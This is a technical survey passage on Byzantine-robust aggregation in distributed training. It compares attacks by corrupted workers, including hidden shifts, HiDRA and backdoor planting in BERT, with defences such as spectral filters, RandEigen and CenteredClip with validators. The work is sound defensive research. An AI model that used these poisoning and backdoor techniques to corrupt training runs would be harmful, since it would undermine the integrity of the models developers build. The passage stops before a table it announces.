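Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, questioned the usual measure of robustness. Most guarantees limit the distance between a rule's output and the honest average. But for a training step to reduce the error, the output must have a positive inner product with the true gradient, meaning that the two point in roughly the same direction. If the gradient is short, an output can be close to it and still point the opposite way.

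In the inner-product manipulation attack, every corrupted worker sends the honest average multiplied by −c, where c is positive. In a one-parameter example with Krum, six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, which average 0.22, and three corrupted workers send −0.1. Krum selects the value with the lowest score. The corrupted workers each score 0.0244 and the lowest-scoring honest worker scores 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1 and the update moves the parameter in the wrong direction.

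In high dimensions, if attackers reverse the true gradient g and scale it by c, the squared distance between their update and an honest one is dσ² + (1 + c)²‖g‖², where σ√d is the length of the noise in an honest update. The attackers' update passes as long as (1 + c)‖g‖ is below σ√d. If the noise is four times as long as the true gradient, they can therefore send a reversed gradient up to three times as long as the true one.

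Xie and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network on 25 workers. With 11 workers corrupted, Krum failed when c was small but withstood the attack when c was large. With 12 corrupted, the median failed at every positive c they tried. They point out that the original tests of Krum used a very long opposite vector, which Krum can reject. Their own tests were also hard on the defenses because almost half the workers were corrupted.

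Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, replaced the fixed formula for z with a search for the largest shift that fits among the honest updates. The attackers choose a harmful direction p and send the honest average plus γp. They increase γ until one of two limits stops them:

- Min-Max: the corrupted update may be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
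- Min-Sum: the sum of its squared distances to the honest updates may be no larger than the largest such sum for an honest update.

With independent noise, the Min-Max and Min-Sum limits both allow a shift of about σ√d, or z ≈ 1. This is about twice the z of 0.47 that the formula in *A Little Is Enough* gives for 10 corrupted workers out of 50. The table below gives results for CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, an older image classifier, also with 10 of 50 workers corrupted. The attackers saw the honest updates but did not know which rule the server used. The last three columns give the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

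| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Baruch and colleagues | Min-Max | Min-Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5% | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 67.6% | 20.5 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Bulyan | 66.9% | 33.8 | 35.5 | 44.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7% | 22.8 | 41.6 | 33.5 |
| Median | 65.5% | 20.7 | 34.7 | 39.6 |

Hiding the honest updates from the attackers did little to weaken the attacks. Against Multi-Krum, Min-Max still lowered accuracy by 31.7 points and Min-Sum by 30.4. The direction of the perturbation mattered more. In a version of the attack designed for Multi-Krum, shifting each parameter in proportion to its standard deviation lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, compared with 14.2 for a shift directly opposite the average gradient.

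The larger shift did not always do more damage. On VGG11, another image classifier, Min-Max lowered Krum's accuracy by 9.7 points, while the older attack lowered it by 24.1. On a dataset of shopping records, the older attack raised Krum's accuracy by 15.8 points. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute this increase to regularization, meaning that a little noise can improve training. Another possible reason, suggested by the distances, is that the corrupted update is an average of many honest ones plus a small shift, so it may be better than the single noisy update that Krum would otherwise select.

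Attacks of this type are still appearing. *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents one that adapts its perturbation to the boundary of the defence's trusted region.

### Less noise to hide in

Attackers hide their changes within the honest workers' noise, so reducing that noise limits how large those changes can be. The simplest way to reduce it is to give each worker more data, which means using fewer, larger workers if the total batch stays the same. The noise of one worker is √n times that of the average of all n, so a shift with z = 0.5 is twice the average's noise with 16 workers and 16 times with 1,024. Treating each GPU as a worker handles scattered faults well, but it therefore allows a much larger hidden shift than treating each replica as a worker.

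Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that some defence of this kind is necessary. Their theorem covers the median, Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and every other rule that processes each step without using what each worker sent in earlier steps. Against such a rule, attackers can keep the model's error above order εV/μ however long training runs, where V is the total variance of a worker's noise and μ measures how sharply the error rises around its minimum.

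Their remedy is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients in place of the latest one:

mₜ = βmₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)gₜ

where gₜ is the gradient at step t, and β is a number just below 1. If the noise is independent from step to step, averaging multiplies its variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β). For β = 0.9 the noise falls to 23% of its former length, and for β = 0.99 to 7%. A constant shift does not average out, so it soon stands out against the quieter honest updates.

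In the example where a worker's noise was four times as long as the gradient, β = 0.9 reduces the noise to 0.92 times the gradient's length. A shift with z = 0.5 then cancels less than half of the gradient. At Krum's limit of z = 1.20, the shift would still be 1.1 times as long as the gradient, so the attackers could barely reverse it. With β = 0.99, the shift at that limit falls to about a third of the gradient's length, but each update reflects roughly the last hundred steps and responds slowly to changes.

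The momentum in optimizers such as Adam does not have this effect because the optimizer applies it after aggregation, when the shift has already passed the rule.

Worker momentum adds no traffic, but each worker needs a buffer as large as a full update, or 140 GB for 70 billion parameters. A replica can spread this buffer over its GPUs, and the buffer could replace the optimizer's own momentum. If each GPU counts as a worker, the buffer does not fit in its memory. Moving the momentum averages to the shard holders does not help, because 1,024 versions of one shard take up just as much memory.

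Karimireddy and colleagues also note that history helps only if the same workers stay corrupted. If the corrupted set can change at every step, no algorithm can converge to the right answer. A run that often replaces machines would need to carefully carry over each worker's identity and momentum.

### Mixing neighbours before aggregation

*Fixing by Mixing*, which supplied the worst-case measure κ, also proposes nearest-neighbour mixing, a step to run before any robust rule. This step replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself. The server then applies Krum, the median or another rule to these averages.

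With 16 workers and three corrupted, each mixed update is an average of 13. A hidden update with z below 1 is closer to every update than the honest updates are, so all three corrupted updates enter every average and shift it by 3z/13, or 0.23z. Krum returns one of these averages, so mixing reduces the attack's shift by more than three-quarters. Plain averaging would give a slightly smaller shift, 0.19z, but mixing also excludes distant updates.

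Mixing also improves the guarantee. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (Gupta, Honsell and colleagues, 2026) restates the result that, with mixing, the trimmed mean and the geometric median come within a constant factor of the lowest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), if n exceeds 2f by a fixed margin. For 16 workers and f = 3, the lowest possible κ is 0.3, which still permits a worst-case bias of 0.55 times the length of an honest worker's noise.

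In the sharded scheme, mixing adds almost no overhead to Krum. As with the geometric median, the holders can work from the 120 distances they already have until they form the final result. Mixing adds more overhead to the coordinate-wise median, because choosing neighbours requires distances between whole updates. This removes the saving from processing one layer at a time, and memory per worker rises from 1.75 GB back to 140 GB.

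### How widely real noise is spread

The factor √d in these attacks is a worst case. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) lists a maximum bias of order √(εd) for the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, in units of the largest standard deviation in any direction. Spectral filters have a bound of order √ε, independent of d. For 70 billion parameters and three corrupted workers out of 16, √(εd) is about 115,000 and √ε is 0.43.

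The larger bound describes a real danger only if the noise is about equally strong in all 70 billion directions. The κ guarantee depends on the total variance V, so d does not appear in it. V equals dσ² when every coordinate has variance σ², but it is far smaller than d times the largest variance when most of the variance lies in a few directions.

Suppose the noise is equally strong in r directions and absent from the rest. The table shows how the geometry changes with r.

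| Directions with noise, r | Length of the noise, in standard deviations | Variation in squared distances between honest updates |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 265,000 | 0.0005% |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 0.14% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 45% |

Concentrating the noise in fewer directions greatly shrinks the bound but does not stop the attack on Krum. With r = 1,000 directions, the distances between honest updates still vary by less than 5%, so an update with z = 0.5 looks more central than all the honest ones. This changes only when r falls to around ten, because some honest updates then land near the centre by chance and Krum may select one of them instead.

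For the same reason, a larger model is not automatically easier to attack. The damage depends on how large a worker's noise is relative to the gradient, and adding parameters can increase the length of both. The networks that Baruch and colleagues attacked had at most a million parameters, yet they lost most of their accuracy because the workers were noisy. A language model that processes 250,000 tokens per replica at each step might be safer, despite having 70,000 times as many parameters.

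Engineers can measure this ratio in an ordinary run without corrupted workers. They can compute the total of all squared distances between updates from sums alone, and dividing that total by n(n − 1) gives V. Estimating r requires the individual distances, which vary by a fraction of about √(2/r). For example, a variation of 1% would suggest that r is about 20,000 directions.

Language data adds a further complication because its gradient noise is probably not normally distributed. Karimireddy and colleagues describe gradient noise as nearly normal for standard image tasks with large batches, but warn that language tasks and unbalanced datasets tend to produce heavy tails, where rare large values contribute much of the average. They give an example of a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of 1.26, and adding honest workers does not close this gap. In a test on MNIST with very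 unequal class sizes and no attackers, models trained with the median, the geometric median or Krum learned only the two most common digits.

Rare words could cause the same problem in a language model. A word's input embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, receives a gradient only from replicas whose batch contains the word. If most batches in a given step don't contain it, the coordinate-wise median of that gradient is zero, and the model learns nothing about the word from the batches that do.

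How much these effects reduce robustness at the scale of large language models is still poorly understood. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025) analyses a rule that uses only the signs of gradients. It describes very high dimension as a limitation of the whole field and leaves for later study how much robustness its own rule loses.

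## Filtering along the direction of greatest variance, and the weakness of doing it in chunks

Corrupted workers that evade Krum by making small shifts still have to push the average in the same direction. Their updates differ from the honest ones along that direction, which raises the variance of the whole set. A spectral filter finds the direction in which the updates vary most and removes the updates that lie farthest out along it.

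### How the filter works

Choudhary and colleagues describe a pattern that several versions share. The filter repeats four steps:

1. Compute the average of the updates and subtract it from each one.
2. Find the direction v, a vector of length 1, along which the updates have the greatest variance. In the language of linear algebra, v is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, and the variance along it, λ, is the top eigenvalue.
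3. If λ is below a threshold ξ, stop and return the average.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each update lies from the average along v, and reduce the weight of the distant ones. The farthest update gets a weight of zero.

The threshold is a multiple of the variance that honest updates should show in their noisiest direction. Published multiples range from √20 (about 4.5) to 9. Setting the threshold therefore requires an estimate of that variance, for example from clean data.

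The five updates from the sharded Krum example illustrate one pass. Their average is (2.8, 1.2), and they vary most along v = (0.75, 0.66), where the variance is 75.5.

| Worker | Update | Position along v | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 1.5 | 0.99 |
| 2 | (9, 5) | 7.2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | (4, 6) | 4.1 | 0.94 |
| 4 | (6, 4) | 4.3 | 0.94 |
| 5 (corrupted) | (−10, −10) | −17.0 | 0 |

Each new weight is 1 minus the ratio of the squared position to 17.0². The greatest variance among the four honest updates is 4, and the threshold is √20 times that, or 17.9. On the second pass the variance is about 4, which is below the threshold, so the filter stops. The output is (5.89, 3.93), which is 0.13 away from the honest average of (6, 4).

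The filter has to find a new direction on every pass because attackers can spread their corrupted updates across several directions. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's own defence, Divide-and-Conquer, makes only one pass, on a random sample of coordinates. Choudhary and colleagues defeated it by placing one corrupted update very far out in one direction and the others much closer in, along a perpendicular direction. The single pass removed only the first. The attackers could then scale up all the corrupted updates together and move the average as far as they liked.

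### Why the bound does not contain d

Suppose a fraction ε of the workers send the honest average plus an offset of length z in some direction. The average of all the updates moves by εz, and the variance along that direction rises by ε(1 − ε)z². To move the average by a distance b, the attackers need z = b/ε, which adds b²(1 − ε)/ε to the variance. The filter stops only when no direction has a variance above ξ, so

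b ≤ √(εξ / (1 − ε))

The error bound does not depend on the number of parameters, because the argument holds for every direction, including the diagonal one in which all coordinates shift slightly at once. A coordinate-wise rule allows an error of order √ε·σ in each of d coordinates, for a total error of order σ√(εd).

Suppose three of 16 workers shift every coordinate by half a standard deviation in the model with 70 billion parameters. This adds about 2.7 billion σ² to the variance along the diagonal, where honest noise has a true variance of σ². A filter that could measure the true variance would easily catch the shift.

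### The covariance matrix and chunks of 1,000 coordinates

The textbook way to find v is to compute the top eigenvector of the d × d covariance matrix, which records how each pair of coordinates varies together. Doing this exactly takes on the order of d³ operations. Choudhary and colleagues put the time at about 150 seconds for d = 10,000 on one processor core. If the time grows as d³, a network with 1.7 million parameters would take 23 years. For 70 billion parameters, the matrix would have 4.9 × 10²¹ entries.

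Implementations therefore cut the updates into chunks of 1,000 coordinates, ran the filter on each chunk separately and joined the results. The running time then grows only in proportion to d, since each chunk takes the same time.

### HiDRA

HiDRA, an attack by Choudhary and colleagues, exploits this shortcut. In each chunk, all the corrupted workers send the same vector, which they find by starting at the honest average and moving backward along that average's direction until the variance just reaches the threshold. The filter then finds no direction with variance above the threshold, so it removes nothing and returns the plain average of the chunk, including the corrupted values.

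With 20% of the workers corrupted and a threshold of √20·σ², where σ² is now the greatest honest variance in a chunk, their formula puts the corrupted vectors about 4.5σ from the honest average. That moves the chunk's average by 0.91σ. The filter's guarantee allows roughly this much error, which would do little harm in a single chunk.

Different chunks cover different coordinates, so their errors are perpendicular and combine by Pythagoras's theorem. If each of c chunks has an error b, the total is

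√(b² + b² + … + b²) = b√c

| Parameters | Chunks, c | √c | Total bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320,000 | 320 | 18 | 16σ |
| 1.7 million | 1,700 | 41 | 37σ |
| 70 billion | 70 million | 8,367 | 7,600σ |

Since c is d/1,000, the bias grows with √d again, as it does for the median.

The experiments used 100 workers, 20 of them corrupted, and the same kinds of small image classifiers as experiments on earlier attacks. The attackers saw all the honest updates in one version and only what their own 20 workers would have sent in the other. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

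| Dataset | Parameters | Attackers see all updates | Attackers see only their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 320,000 | 87 | 86 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 320,000 | 70 | 65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.7 million | 62 | 26 |

On MNIST, accuracy fell from 94% to 7%, which is worse than random guessing among ten digits. Older attacks lowered accuracy by less than five points in the same setting. The measured bias closely followed the predicted growth with √d. The attack was weaker on CIFAR-10 when the attackers had to estimate the honest average from their own updates, probably because a poor estimate points the shift in a less harmful direction. Accuracy still fell sharply with fewer corrupted workers, by 74 points on Fashion-MNIST with 5% corrupted and by more than 20 points on CIFAR-10 with 10% corrupted.

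The implementation helped the attackers by using the same threshold for every chunk, based on the noisiest one, so they could move a low-variance chunk by many times its own standard deviation. Choudhary and colleagues point out that separate thresholds would not remove the weakness, because each one must still exceed the natural variance of its chunk.

### The same direction from an n × n matrix

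The d³ cost is avoidable when there are few workers. Once the average has gone, n updates span at most n − 1 directions, and the direction of greatest variance lies among them. So the filter can work with a table of inner products between updates, which has only n rows and n columns:

Gᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − μ)·(xⱼ − μ)

where μ is the average. Let u be the top eigenvector of G, with length 1, and g its eigenvalue. Then the greatest variance is λ = g/n, and update i lies at position √g·uᵢ along v. These are the only quantities that steps 2 to 4 use, so the filter never needs to compute v itself. The answer is exact apart from rounding.

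Building G takes on the order of n²d operations, and inner products add up across shards just as squared distances do. In fact, the sharded scheme needs no new products at all, because the squared distances Dᵢⱼ that the holders already add up for Krum determine G:

Gᵢⱼ = −½ (Dᵢⱼ − Rᵢ − Rⱼ + A)

Here Rᵢ is the average of row i of the distance table, including the zero on the diagonal, and A is the average of the whole table. For worker 1 in the five-worker example, R₁ is 82.8 and A is 155.84, so G₁₁ = 4.88. This matches the squared length of (2.2, −0.2), which is worker 1's update minus the average update.

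Later passes reuse the same table with new weights. With 16 workers, the whole filter therefore needs the same 480-byte all-reduce as Krum, some work on a 16 × 16 matrix, and one weighted average at the end. The arithmetic on the long vectors remains about 0.0015% of a training step.

Choudhary and colleagues call the computational bottleneck fundamental. They prove that, for a certain class of inputs, any fast rule with a dimension-independent bound would also give a fast way to find the direction of greatest variance. The proof soundly links the two problems but doesn't show that either requires much computation. They note in footnotes that approximate methods find the direction in about n²d operations, which is a small amount of computation when there are few workers.

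Chunking was the slower choice in their experiments. With chunks of 1,000 coordinates, the matrix work takes on the order of 1,000² operations per parameter, compared with 100² for the inner products between 100 workers' vectors. Filtering whole vectors would have needed about a hundredth of the arithmetic with 100 workers, and about 1/4,000 with 16.

Chunking still saves memory. Filtering whole vectors needs 140 GB per replica, as Krum does, while a chunked filter can process 1,000 coordinates and keep only the result before moving to the next chunk.

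### RandEigen

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, took a different route to a filter on whole vectors. The team, which includes two of the researchers behind HiDRA, named the method RandEigen. It begins with a random projection that shortens each update to

k = log(d) / 0.1²

numbers. With the natural logarithm, this is about 1,250 for a network with 262,000 parameters and 2,500 for one with 70 billion.

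RandEigen then finds the direction of greatest variance among the shortened updates by power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the k × k covariance matrix. Each multiplication stretches the vector's part along the direction of greatest variance more than any other part, so the vector gradually turns towards that direction. RandEigen then removes updates at random, each with a probability proportional to its distance from the average along this direction, and always removes the farthest one. Finally, it averages the full-length versions of the remaining updates.

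RandEigen also replaces the fixed threshold. It stops when the top eigenvalue changes by no more than one part in 100,000 between two passes, because removing corrupted updates should lower the eigenvalue until only ordinary variation remains. It also stops after 2nε passes, or if fewer than (1 − 5ε)n updates are left. Nobody has to measure the variance of honest updates in advance, and there is no longer a fixed threshold for HiDRA to target.

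Lee and colleagues tested the method on small image classifiers with 100 workers and on BERT, an older language model, with 20 workers. The table gives some of the results with 20% of the workers corrupted.

| Test | Plain averaging | Chunked filter | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST accuracy under HiDRA | 10.0% | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST accuracy under HiDRA | 8.8% | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| BERT accuracy under HiDRA | 44.8% | 43.7% | 92.7% |
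| MNIST accuracy under an attack on the trimmed mean | 14.7% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Success rate of a backdoor in BERT | 100% | 9.1% | 6.6% |
| Success rate of a targeted attack on MNIST | 100% | 30% | 10% |

Under HiDRA, the chunked filter did about as badly as plain averaging, as expected of a filter that removes nothing. RandEigen kept accuracy close to its normal level, and it lowered accuracy by less than two points when there was no attack.

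The paper's ten attacks include HiDRA on images and HiDRA on BERT, counted separately. Two others poison the training data of a single central model, and RandEigen cut their success rates from 87% to 4.2% and from 93% to 3.1%. In the last attack, corrupted workers edit the model directly to plant a backdoor. RandEigen cut its success rate from 94.3% to 2.4% when 20% of the workers were corrupted.

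HiDRA is easy to spot in whole vectors because the corrupted workers all send the same offset in every chunk, and together these form one very large offset in a single direction. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the version of HiDRA they tested is tailored to the sharp thresholds of older filters. None of the ten attacks targets RandEigen, so the results show that it stops existing attacks but are little evidence that it would stop an attacker who knows how it works. Lee and colleagues also warn that RandEigen may not protect against attacks that add only a small bias at each step.

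RandEigen took about 2.4 seconds to aggregate the gradients for one step of the image classifiers, while the chunked filter took about 37. Larger chunks slowed the chunked filter, from 35 seconds at 1,000 coordinates per chunk to 263 at 5,000. For BERT, RandEigen took about 1.7 seconds and the chunked filter about 37. BERT has some 500 times as many parameters as the image classifiers, and a chunked filter's time should grow in proportion, so the BERT runs may have aggregated only part of the model.

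The comparison leaves out the n × n matrix. For 100 workers and 262,000 parameters, computing its inner products takes about 2.6 billion operations, which a modern GPU can do in a few milliseconds.

With 16 workers and 70 billion parameters, RandEigen would build a 2,500 × 2,500 matrix to find a direction in a space of at most 15 dimensions. The projection takes about 80,000 operations per parameter, more than 200 times the 360 needed for the exact distances. This is still practical, at 0.3% of the computation in a training step, but it gives an approximate answer when an exact one takes less arithmetic. Projection takes less arithmetic than the exact distances only above roughly 3,300 workers. Federated learning across many phones could involve that many, but a run whose workers are model replicas is unlikely to.

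### The published guarantee

The proof for RandEigen assumes that ε is at most 1/12. With 16 workers this allows one corrupted worker, and a run would need 36 workers to tolerate three. In the experiments the method worked well beyond this limit, up to about a third of the workers. Lee and colleagues prove that, on average over the filter's random choices, the bias is at most

√20 (2/ε + 2) · √λₕ

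where λₕ is the greatest variance among the honest updates. The factor in front is 116 when ε is 1/12, 152 for one corrupted worker in 16, and about 900 for one in 100. It grows as the share of corrupted workers shrinks, although the danger shrinks too, so the bound must be very loose when few workers are corrupted.

Even at its tightest, RandEigen's guarantee allows more bias than HiDRA caused when it defeated the chunked filter. With ε = 1/12 and 1.7 million parameters, the guarantee allows at least 116σ, while HiDRA's formula gives a total bias of about 23σ.

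The stopping rule is also hard to apply when there are few workers. Every pass removes at least one update. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, going from 16 updates to 15 raises the top eigenvalue by about 7%, so the eigenvalue cannot settle to within one part in 100,000. The filter would instead run until it reached one of its other limits, which would be after at most two passes with one corrupted worker in 16.

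### What is left of the bound with few workers

Every spectral filter has a more basic problem. Its guarantee depends on the greatest variance among the honest updates, and with few workers that variance grows with d, even though d does not appear explicitly in the guarantee.

Suppose honest updates have independent noise with variance σ² in each of d coordinates. Their total variance is about dσ², and n updates can spread it over at most n − 1 directions. The greatest variance is therefore about

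λₕ ≈ dσ²/n

For 16 workers and 70 billion parameters, this is 4.4 billion σ², although the true variance in any direction chosen beforehand is only σ². The filter chooses its direction after seeing the updates, so the direction follows the random noise in these 16 workers' updates. Choudhary and colleagues use the same fact in an appendix, where they give the sampling error of a covariance matrix as order d/n, but they do not apply it to the guarantee.

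The filter now misses the half-σ shift that seemed easy to catch. The shift adds 2.7 billion σ² to the variance along its direction, and noise brings the total to about 3.5 billion σ², still below the 4.4 billion σ² that honest noise produces in other directions. Setting the threshold from the true variance would not help, because the filter would then remove honest updates one after another and leave the corrupted ones.

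In general, f corrupted workers that all send the same shift of zσ per coordinate stay below the honest noise as long as z is less than 1/√f. For three workers the limit is 0.58. Substituting this limit into the bias of the average, εzσ√d, gives

largest hidden bias = σ√(εd/n)

The usual bound for the median and other simple rules is σ√(εd), up to constant factors. For 16 workers with three corrupted, this is about 114,600σ, compared with about 28,600σ for the filter. With a handful of workers, the filter's bound is smaller by a factor of √n, here 4, and both bounds grow with √d.

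A factor of 4 is still useful. The next table uses the earlier example, in which one worker's noise is four times as long as the true gradient, to compare how far three corrupted workers out of 16 can push each rule's output with a hidden shift.

| Rule | Bias, in multiples of σ√d | Bias, relative to the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.20 | 4.8 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| Spectral filter, threshold at √20 times the honest variance | 0.25 | 1.0 |
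| Spectral filter, threshold at the honest variance | 0.11 | 0.4 |

With a tight threshold, the attackers can cancel less than half of the gradient. At the usual multiple of √20, they can cancel nearly all of it, and the filter is barely better than the median. Both rows for the filter assume that someone knows how much variance 16 honest updates would show.

The average of n honest updates has noise of length σ√(d/n), so the filter's bound is √ε times the noise already in training. The filter also has an advantage over Krum when the same total batch is split among more workers, because the ratio of bound to noise stays the same for the filter but rises for Krum.

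Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data*, also found that the error again depends on the dimension d. They analysed training with a spectral filter and up to a quarter of the workers corrupted, and their error bound contains a term proportional to d divided by the number of workers. Larger batches shrink this term but not a separate term for differences between the workers' datasets, which remains even when every worker uses all its data at each step.

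The variance in the bound already sums the noise over all coordinates, so when the noise is equally strong in each, the bound counts the dimension twice and is too pessimistic. It also holds only with a probability that depends on the number of workers. With three corrupted workers out of 16, the proof allows the bound to fail with probability up to 99.7% in a single step.

### Noise in fewer directions

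Real gradient noise is probably concentrated in fewer than d directions, which helps the filter. If the noise has variance σ² in r directions and none elsewhere, the greatest variance of n updates along any direction is about σ²(1 + √(r/n))², by the Marchenko–Pastur law for random matrices. The table applies this formula to 16 workers, three of them corrupted, and again omits constant factors.

| Directions with noise, r | Greatest variance among 16 updates | Filter's bound | Bound from total variance, σ√(εr) |
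|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 4.4 billion σ² | 28,600σ | 114,600σ |
| 1 million | 63,000σ² | 109σ | 433σ |
| 1,000 | 79σ² | 3.9σ | 14σ |
| 10 | 3.2σ² | 0.8σ | 1.4σ |

The filter's bound becomes independent of dimension only when the number of workers is at least comparable to r. With 16 workers, this requires the noise to be concentrated in about a dozen directions.

*Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) uses the Marchenko–Pastur law itself as the test and looks for eigenvalues that do not fit it. But it again checks large models layer by layer, and its experiments stop at 345 million parameters.

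### How much chunking loses

The same limit on the number of directions changes the argument against filtering in chunks. The factor √c compares the bias of a whole vector with that of one chunk, but a whole vector also contains more honest noise. It is fairer to compare filtering in chunks with a filter that processes the whole vector at once.

If each chunk's threshold is proportional to its own honest variance, the squared bias of the chunked filter is proportional to the sum of the chunks' greatest variances, which cannot exceed the total variance V. The greatest variance of the whole vector is at least V/(n − 1), because n updates vary in at most n − 1 directions. Chunking can therefore raise the bound on the bias by at most a factor of √(n − 1), however many parameters the model has. This factor is 3.9 for 16 workers and 9.9 for 100, far below the √c of 8,367 for 70 billion parameters.

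If the noise is equally strong in every direction, the loss is even smaller. For 16 workers and chunks of 1,000 coordinates, the Marchenko–Pastur formula gives 0.28σ√(εd) with chunks and 0.25σ√(εd) without them, a difference of 13%.

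## Sharded aggregation when the machines that aggregate may cheat

In the all-to-all scheme, a corrupted worker can skip the robust rule for its own shard and send everyone arbitrary numbers. Three corrupted workers out of 16 would control about 13 billion of the model's 70 billion parameters, and no median or filter would limit the damage to them. The other workers cannot tell that the result is wrong, because none of them has every worker's gradient for that shard.

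Gorbunov and colleagues designed their butterfly all-reduce to catch such workers. In their setting, each worker trains the whole model, fewer than half of the workers are corrupted, and nobody has to trust any particular machine. The protocol combines random recomputation of gradients with a robust rule whose output is easy to check.

### CenteredClip

The rule is CenteredClip, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed together with worker momentum. It averages the updates but limits how hard each one can pull. Starting from a guess v, it repeatedly replaces v with

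v + (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

An update within distance τ of v pulls with its full difference from v, and a more distant one pulls with length τ. The process settles where the pulls cancel:

Σᵢ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖) = 0

A very large τ gives the ordinary mean and a very small one gives the geometric median. For values in between, f corrupted workers can move the result by roughly τf/n, however large their updates are.

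The next table shows five workers' versions of a shard with two numbers. With τ = 5, the solution is v = (5, 3).

| Worker | Version | Difference from v | After clipping | Projection on (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (7, 3) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1.6 |
| 2 | (5, 6) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) | 1.8 |
| 3 | (4, 5) | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 0.4 |
| 4 | (7, 2) | (2, −1) | (2, −1) | 1.0 |
| 5 (corrupted) | (−10, −17) | (−15, −20) | (−3, −4) | −4.8 |

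The clipped differences add up to (0, 0), as the equation requires. The result is 1.25 away from the honest average of (5.75, 4), while the plain average of all five is 5.25 away.

The equation makes CenteredClip easy to verify. Each term depends only on v and one worker's version, so once the aggregator announces v, every worker can compute its own term. But each term is as long as the shard, so publishing them all would take as much traffic as sending every update to everyone. The workers therefore publish only the projection of each term on a random direction, which is a single number.

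### One step of the protocol

1. Each worker computes a gradient on a batch that a public random seed determines. It cuts the gradient into n pieces and publishes a cryptographic hash of each piece.
2. It sends piece j to worker j, which checks the piece against its hash.
3. Worker j runs CenteredClip on the n versions of its shard, publishes a hash of the result, and then sends the result to everyone.
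4. The workers jointly draw a random number and expand it into a random direction z, which has one entry per parameter.
5. For every shard, each worker publishes the distance between its own version and the result, and the projection of its clipped difference on z.
6. Everyone checks that the n projections for each shard add up to zero.
7. The same random number selects a few workers as validators, who recompute other workers' gradients.

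In the example, the projections onto z = (0.8, 0.6) add up to zero. If the aggregator had returned (5, 2), they would add up to about 2.4.

As in SketchGuard, the hash of the result has to be public before anyone knows z. An aggregator that already knew z could return (5.885, 1.789), which is 1.5 away from the correct result, but the projections would add up to 0.001. If z is revealed only after the hash is public, a false result has no chance of passing in exact arithmetic, though a real system has to allow for rounding.

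The joint draw also needs a fixed order. Each worker first publishes a hash of a random string and reveals the string only after all the hashes are published. The workers then combine the strings to produce the random number. Without the hashes, the last worker to reveal its string could choose it to control the result. If a worker doesn't reveal its string, the others ban it and draw again.

Publishing gradient hashes at the start stops a worker from later denying what it sent. The public seed, which comes from the previous step's draw, stops a worker from searching for a batch whose correctly computed gradient would do damage.

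### Validators and accusations

Corrupted workers can publish false projections. An honest aggregator detects them because it has every version of its shard and can recompute all the projections. But a corrupted aggregator can return a false result while corrupted workers publish projections that bring the sum back to zero.

A distance check limits the error that such cheating can introduce. If more than half of the workers report that the result is too far from their own version, all of them repeat the aggregation of that shard. In the proofs, the limit is about 3.9 times the typical length of one worker's noise in the shard, so this check alone cannot rule out a harmful result.

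The validators close this gap. Instead of computing its own next gradient, a validator recomputes its target's gradient from the step just finished. The batch is public, so the validator should get the same numbers, and it compares them with the hashes, distances and projections that the target published. If anything differs, it accuses the target. Every worker then repeats the calculation, and they ban the target and any aggregator that covered for it if the accusation was correct, or the validator if it was false. Each accusation therefore removes at least one corrupted worker, which limits how often attackers can slow training with false accusations.

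Attackers cannot limit their cheating to steps in which no one checks them, because validators are drawn after the attackers have committed. With seven of 16 workers corrupted and one validator, an honest validator checks a corrupted worker in about 26% of steps. If all seven cheat at every step, validators should catch the last of them after about 37 steps on average.

Some violations are visible only to one worker, for example when another worker sends it nothing. The affected worker can then remove the offender, but only by leaving the run itself. This keeps corrupted workers from increasing their share, since trading one for one takes them from seven of 16 to six of 14. However, an ordinary fault can also remove two honest replicas, because a broken connection between them looks the same as a refusal to send. Losing both would reduce a 16-replica run's capacity by an eighth.

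Recomputation also defeats the hidden attacks that get past Krum and the median. A validator compares an update with the exact gradient for the same batch, so batch noise cannot conceal an attack, however many parameters the model has.

The convergence proofs rely mainly on banning workers caught cheating. When the number of cheating workers is unknown to the honest ones, the proofs set τ to infinity, which turns CenteredClip into plain averaging. Training still converges because each corrupted worker can cheat only a limited number of times before a validator catches it. The proofs cover at most about 10% corrupted workers, or one in 16, although the experiments tested much larger shares.

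### The cost of checking

Each worker sends and receives about 2d numbers in the two exchanges, as in an ordinary all-reduce. It also publishes a few values for each of the n shards. Each worker receives these values from all n workers, which adds n² sets of values and brings its total communication to order d + n². Checking the equation directly would require every version of every shard, which is of order dn numbers.

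The next table applies this to 70 billion parameters, assuming that a hash, a distance and a projection together take 40 bytes. Relaying the published values between workers would multiply the third column by a small constant.

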